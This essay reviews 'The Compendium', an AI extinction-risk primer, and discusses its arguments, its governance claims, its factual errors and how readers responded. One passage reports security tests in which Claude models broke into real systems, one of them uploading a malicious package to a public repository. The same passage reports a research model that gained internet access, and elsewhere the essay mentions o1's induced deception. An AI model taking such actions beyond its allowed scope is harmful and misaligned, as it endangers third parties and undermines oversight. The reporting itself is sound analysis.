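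The Compendium extends the charge to technical research. It says that companies can use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to advance the race. It dismisses scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check, as fixing visible faults one at a time, which helps Anthropic sell chatbots. One reader correctly objected that the document never explains how interpretability would speed up the race, and that scalable oversight covers too many different methods to dismiss together. A method can also earn money and make AI safer, so Anthropic's profit from scalable oversight doesn't show that it fails to improve safety.

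The Compendium accuses Anthropic of breaking its word by releasing Claude after writing that it generally did not publish "this kind of work" because it did not want to speed up AI progress. In that passage, Anthropic was writing about publishing research. It went on to say that it had held back the first Claude in 2022 and had begun to release it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. One can still criticise the release, but the Compendium's quotation leaves out Anthropic's open account of it.

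### Waiting for proof of danger

The authors' broadest complaint about governance is what they call the reactive framework, in which governments act only after someone has shown that a danger is real. They say this reverses the burden of proof used in other risky industries, where a company must show that its product is safe before selling it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a similar wish to avoid strong commitments until there is compelling evidence.

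The Compendium counts companies' scaling policies as part of this framework. A reader objected that these policies are proactive. A company defines a dangerous level of ability before any model has it, sets out tests for it, and promises to have safeguards ready when a model reaches it, rather than waiting until someone is hurt.

That is a fair description of the design, but the Compendium also objected that companies can rewrite the policies whenever they like. The reader thought changes were sensible while everyone was still learning and no government enforced anything. Events since then support the Compendium's objection. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points to a footnote in one version of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without adequate protection. People would need those safeguards most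 in that situation. In February 2026, according to Frontier Voices' *Competition*, Anthropic dropped the policy's core pledge.

The authors also doubt that a warning shot, an AI incident serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from, would bring governments together, because people explain each advance away. Once a machine can do something, they stop calling it real intelligence. The Compendium cites the argument over OpenAI's o1 model as a recent example, saying that people had questioned reports of its deceptive behaviour. But the critics' specific complaint was that the testers had deliberately induced the deception to see whether the model was capable of it, which is different from finding that it deceives people unprompted. Another reader doubted the general point too, since the US government was already taking AI seriously in 2024 without any disaster.

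The claim can be tested against incidents from 2026. In "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access.

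The companies did not explain these incidents away, and governments also acted. AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Transformer, in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), described three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One would also let it require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow.

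It is hard to know how much of this the incidents caused. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* reported in August that the administration was already regularly blocking releases of frontier models, without specifying its criteria, and that three states had passed frontier safety laws. The accord is voluntary, and none of the three bills is law. In June, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the United States and China, and none has followed the incidents. The Compendium's claim was too strong as a claim about coordination of any kind, but it has held up so far for the coordination it calls for, an international agreement to stop the race.

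The companies' leaders have also changed their positions. Leahy said in 2024 that in Amodei's place he would go to the president and plead for help in stopping everyone at once. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve AI's abilities more slowly. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his proposals for legislation, which include outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. But Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and Leahy wanted people to have this disagreement in the open. Tegmark, a physicist who opposes the race, likewise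 sees AI safety people splitting into two camps, one of which wants to race to superintelligence "safely".

### What the authors ask people to do

The Compendium calls for global institutions strong enough to stop the race, and leaves most of the design to A Narrow Path. Miotti had already proposed one design, the Multinational AGI Consortium, with Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis. It would be a single international body with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) includes it in a review of such proposals.

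The Compendium asks much less of ordinary readers. It asks them to learn the arguments, talk to friends, post about AI and write to politicians. Leahy warned listeners against giving up everything for the cause, because most people who try will burn out. He suggested spending an hour or two a week on it, starting by writing down what future they want, what they don't understand and whom they could ask. He also said that most of what needs doing is very boring.

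Leahy said that many of the politicians and billionaires he met had never had the arguments for AI extinction risk explained to them, let alone rejected them. Politicians get more information than they can attend to, and they can't safely raise a subject that voters find weird. Regular, polite letters help with both problems. Leahy knew a man who emailed his representatives a weekly summary of AI news and got three meetings as a result, and he wanted two people doing this in every American state.

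One sympathetic reader found it awkward that The Compendium calls AI risk the most important issue in the world, says nearly everyone is handling it badly, and then asks people to post on Twitter and talk to their friends. The reader thought someone considering leaving a good job to work on AI risk would want a more ambitious example. They suggested the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose outreach and policy work had probably achieved far more in the last few years than their technical research, and about ten less famous people who had left research to advise policymakers.

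The authors replied that the section they cut before publication was meant to explain how small civic acts add up to preventing extinction. Without it, the argument has a gap between what readers can do and that goal. Leahy's explanation fills part of the gap, since letters can lead to meetings and meetings can make a subject respectable. It doesn't explain how making the subject respectable in Washington would lead to an agreement that China would also keep.

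A more hostile reader thought the whole programme hopeless because fewer than a dozen people turned up to protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. But a small organisation could do more than that turnout suggested. ControlAI went directly to lawmakers, with briefings in Congress and a similar campaign in Britain, where by the end of 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. These were professional campaigners who could offer meetings and had already drafted bills, so their success is weak evidence of what a reader with one spare hour a week could achieve. A briefing or a signature also does not commit a lawmaker to vote for a ban on superintelligence, and neither country has passed one.

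## Writing for readers new to AI, and how they and others responded

The Compendium aims to explain AI risk to beginners, persuade them that the race to AGI must stop, and recruit them to help stop it. The summary by Leahy and colleagues begins by promising readers an understanding of the current landscape and ends with "We need your help to get there."

These aims conflict. A writer explaining a disputed subject has to give the best objections and admit doubt, but has reason to say less about both when also trying to persuade. Recruits need something they can start on this week and a sense of urgency, which a careful account of what nobody knows can weaken.

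When Docker asked whether humanity should ever build AGI, Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that the choice belonged to humanity or democracy, and that he should get only a vote. That view makes explaining the risk to lay readers especially important, because people need to hear the case on both sides to vote well. In their announcement, the authors asked people who disagreed to say where the argument lost them, but the debate took place in a comment thread on LessWrong, where a beginner was unlikely to look.

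### Confidence and anger

One commenter there thought the introduction would lose a lot of laypeople. When the commenter raised the subject with relatives and friends, they almost always imagined that an AGI would be much like a person, cooperative and ethical by default, so it would need some special reason to kill everyone. The commenter wanted the introduction to admit early on that the claim sounds crazy and promise that the reasons were coming, without giving the full answer there.

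One of the authors replied that this kind of hedging makes writers sound "far more uncertain and defensive" than they want to. The authors preferred to state plainly what they thought the evidence supported. But the commenter hadn't really asked for a hedge, since a writer can warn readers that a claim will come as a shock and still be certain of it.

Another writer who had tried to introduce AI risk to lay readers wanted to avoid the choice. In *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, the writer says an ideal essay of this kind answers objections so subtly that readers don't notice, but admits to having done this for only a few common ones. Answering the objection from friends and relatives this way would be particularly hard, because the Compendium gives little argument for the step they question.

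The prologue of The Compendium is more combative than the other chapters. It refers to "machines of hateful competition" and follows the old saying about good people doing nothing with a warning that if the reader does nothing, evil triumphs. A commenter suggested replacing "hateful" with "indifferent", arguing that indifference is more likely and would be enough to cause extinction. The commenter also worried that talk of evil would sound like an accusation that AI developers want to cause harm, and that readers who found this absurd might decide the authors didn't understand the situation and stop reading.

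The authors replied that they had chosen the adversarial tone deliberately and that the rest of the document didn't share it. They said they would wait for more feedback to see whether the tone put people off.

The word "hateful" is hard to defend, because *The Compendium*'s summary says that AI systems threaten humanity "not because they are malicious". The phrase was probably a jab at *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic essay that Amodei had published a few weeks earlier, but a reader new to AI would miss the reference. But the commenter who compared misaligned AI to bank robbers thought it was dishonest to call such a system anything other than hostile.

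The word "evil" is closer to what Leahy thinks of the people in the race. He told the Future of Life Institute that anyone who races because somebody else would otherwise build AGI first is "the bad guy", even if racing is rational for them. But he also said that bad systems cause most bad things, and evil individuals only a small minority. He gave Germany, his own country, as an example of mostly fine people in a system that led to terrible results. A beginner who reads only that evil will triumph misses this explanation, which is more useful for understanding why the race continues.

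### Evolution and the readers it might lose

The introduction opens with "A few million years ago, something very strange happened." It goes on to say that a brain about three times the size of a chimpanzee's gave humans far more than three times the impact on the world. A commenter warned that this opening would probably turn away about 40% of Americans, along with any politician who needs their support, and thought the authors could make the same point without that sentence.

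Another commenter called this naive popularity-seeking. The commenter said that evolution is true and that writers should argue from true premises. Arguments invented to suit an audience would have little to do with why anyone came to worry about AI, in the commenter's view, and people would be right to dismiss them.

Another commenter agreed that every premise should be true but thought writers could choose which true premises to use, since there are enough sound arguments for AI risk to make a complete case without some of them. The commenter asked whether you would have to talk a creationist out of creationism before you could convince them that AGI is dangerous. The defender of the opening conceded that you probably wouldn't, but said a creationist can still follow a comparison with evolution, because most of its force comes from its logic, and can work out how it applies to AI.

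The commenter replied that most people won't do that work, because they see a hundred plausible messages a week that all claim to be important. If a message needs translating, they will rely on interpretations from their own community's reviewers and viral posts, and each retelling may distort it. The commenter therefore proposed separate compendiums for different audiences, such as Democrats and Republicans, or a single version that carefully avoided the sore points of both.

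A former creationist then argued for keeping evolution in the Compendium. The commenter said that most American creationists are religious conservatives, and that most religious conservatives deny that human extinction is even possible. They also strongly resist new worldviews like the one the Compendium offers. Persuading them would take a completely different style of argument, which the commenter thought other organisations could make better. PauseAI's American branch had already begun to make progress with religious groups.

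This is the strongest reply in the exchange, though it is one person's account of a very large group. Nobody in the thread knew how many creationists would stop reading at a mention of evolution, as one of the commenters who wanted the opening changed admitted. Changing the one sentence, as the first commenter asked, would have lost little, but it probably wouldn't have gained The Compendium 40% of the country as readers either.

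The Buddhism and AI Initiative adapted the material for a religious audience. It drew on the Compendium for its history of the AGI movement, presented its criticism as a matter of "wrong view", a Buddhist term, and planned courses and workshops for Buddhist communities and teachers. This is similar to the separate versions the commenter wanted, but the initiative did the rewriting itself and took only the parts it could use.

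### One worldview under a grand title

One commenter disliked the title, which they found grandiose. They thought the authors might believe the document justified it, but were more sceptical themselves, and felt the same way about the title *Situational Awareness*. A compendium is supposed to gather what is known about a subject, so the word implies a completeness that the text doesn't always provide.

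The promise caused trouble with people who already had views about AI. The same commenter thought the chapter on AI safety was a reasonable summary for newcomers, but nowhere near long or detailed enough to convince anyone who disagreed with it. The commenter who had found no detailed argument for extinction blamed the summary for promising one, and suggested stating openly that the document doesn't contain it. That would be honest with beginners, but awkward in a document that asks them to help stop the companies.

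The most hostile commenter thought that no rewriting would help, that the document added nothing new, and that its rationalist language (the style of the community around LessWrong) would repel the largest groups that might otherwise support the cause. The authors had set out to avoid that jargon, but it is a hard habit to break. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy told people who join the race that each of them was "an agent of Moloch", without explaining that Moloch is rationalist writers' name for destructive competition that none of the competitors want.

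### Numbers that a beginner can't check

Factual errors matter more in a text for beginners, who are unlikely to notice them. The Compendium equated a data centre's electricity use with that of 1,000 households, but this confused power, the rate at which the centre draws electricity, with energy, the total it uses over time. A commenter caught the mistake and calculated both power and energy for Llama-3-405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

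Meta trained that model on about 16,000 H100 chips. Each needs around 1,500 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so the cluster draws 24 megawatts. An average American household uses 10,800 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.23 kilowatts on average, so the running cluster needs as much power as about 19,000 households. The training run used about 41 million kilowatt-hours, as much as 3,800 households use in a year. This household count is lower because the cluster would use that much energy in about 72 days, a fifth of a year. But a power company has to supply 24 megawatts for as long as the cluster is running, and after finishing one model the owner goes on to train or run another.

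The Compendium said that the first cluster with 100,000 chips, which Meta was building, would go online later in 2024. A commenter pointed out that xAI's cluster had been running since September and that Microsoft had probably had one since May. Even the news article that The Compendium cited said that two other companies had already been talking about their own clusters.

The Compendium's figures for the cost of training were also doubtful. It quoted an estimate by Paul Graham, a technology investor, that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance had fallen a hundredfold in each of the previous two years, or 10,000-fold in total. A commenter replied that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train for its release in March 2023, someone should have been able to train its equal for $10,000 by March 2025, which the commenter found hard to believe. The corrected GPT-2 figure also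 casts doubt on the estimate, since it shows a fall of only about 170-fold in five years.

The Compendium also claims that the barrier to entry in AI is low and quickly falling. A commenter replied that this is true for matching an older model, but that building a leading one takes more and more money. The first company to reach a new level of ability probably creates the most danger, because nobody has experience managing it yet. The claim also fits poorly with the Compendium's own argument that a few very rich companies drive progress by spending.

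Most of these mistakes made rapid progress look easier to sustain than it was, though the one about the first large cluster made the industry look slower. None undermines the main argument, but The Compendium asks beginners to talk to others, and a beginner who repeats the household figure to a sceptical engineer will not persuade them.

### Who read it

The Compendium drew its fullest response from people who already followed the subject. The LessWrong thread was long and detailed, and someone made an audio version of the announcement by Shimi, Alfour and colleagues, *The Compendium, A full argument about extinction risk from AGI*. The same announcement by Leahy and colleagues scored 9 on the Effective Altruism Forum and received one comment. The commenter asked about a footnote that gave the "cost of training per 1m tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text a model processes), and called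 this a very weird unit because the cost depends on the model's size and how efficiently the chips run. Readers there may have disliked a document that counts many effective altruists among the people driving the race, or they may have already read it on LessWrong.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave *The Compendium* its warmest endorsement. *A path to human autonomy*, an essay about how humanity should handle AGI, quotes him as saying that he basically endorsed the whole thing and considered it "probably the best first source to link e.g. policymakers to right now". He wanted it to become the standard source for newcomers without a technical background. His strong recommendation is still an expert's opinion of what beginners need, and it was circulating among people already deep in arguments about what to do. The essay that quotes him, for instance, argues against pausing large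 training runs because companies would move their researchers to finding better algorithms and might then train far more capable models when the pause ended.

The interviews reached more people, but listeners were not necessarily new to AI and may not have opened The Compendium. The Future of Life Institute episode has about 5,100 plays on one hosting page, and the institute also released it as a video, so its full audience was probably larger. On 30 March 2025, Leahy and Alfour appeared on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast with a largely technical audience and a sponsor that was hiring machine-learning engineers. They discussed jobs, democratic institutions and three levels of AI safety: making a system share people's goals, making it accept correction, and limiting what it can do.

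Nobody seems to have published a measure of how the Compendium affected lay readers. The authors heard fewer complaints about the thin argument from non-technical readers. This could mean that beginners were satisfied, but beginners are also less likely to notice a missing step or write to the authors about it. When the subject came up, the commenter's friends and relatives had immediately asked why an AGI would kill everyone, which suggests that laypeople want that step explained as much as experts do.

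A simple experiment could settle several of these disputes. Newcomers could read different versions of the introduction, with and without the line about evolution or an admission that the claim sounds crazy. The experimenters would record how many finish it, what they remember and whether they change their minds, measuring each separately because a reader can understand the argument and still reject it.

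### Two works with larger audiences

Even the Compendium's most hostile commenter accepted that the public will read long documents about AGI. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published a few months earlier, had similar themes and found a fairly substantial audience. Aschenbrenner had also worked at OpenAI, and he described a race that the American government could hope to win. The Compendium asked readers to oppose that race, a position that is harder to promote in Washington.

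*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commercially published book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025, four months after it was announced. It had a coordinated launch, and alexvermeer's *'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' release day!* offered discussion questions, support for reading groups and updates on press coverage. In a reading group, beginners can ask questions that the text didn't answer, which they can't do on a website with no discussion around it.

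One LessWrong reviewer called the first two parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience. The reviewer thought the last part was pretty bad, found that the book left out crucial counterarguments, and wasn't persuaded by its thesis, but would still happily recommend it to laypeople. Wentworth had given the Compendium much the same praise less than a year before. Both were judging on behalf of beginners, so their opinions don't establish which work beginners would find clearer.

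The attention didn't last. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which introduces a March 2026 interview with Soares, describes a public that had moved on to using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties.

Six months later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, set it off. The Compendium's hostile commenter had claimed that the public ignored alignment because the arguments were unconvincing, not because people were unaware of it. The panic is evidence against that, since many people had evidently never heard that researchers took the danger seriously. But they learned it from someone leaving one of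 the companies, which probably caught their attention in a way that an introduction by outside critics could not.
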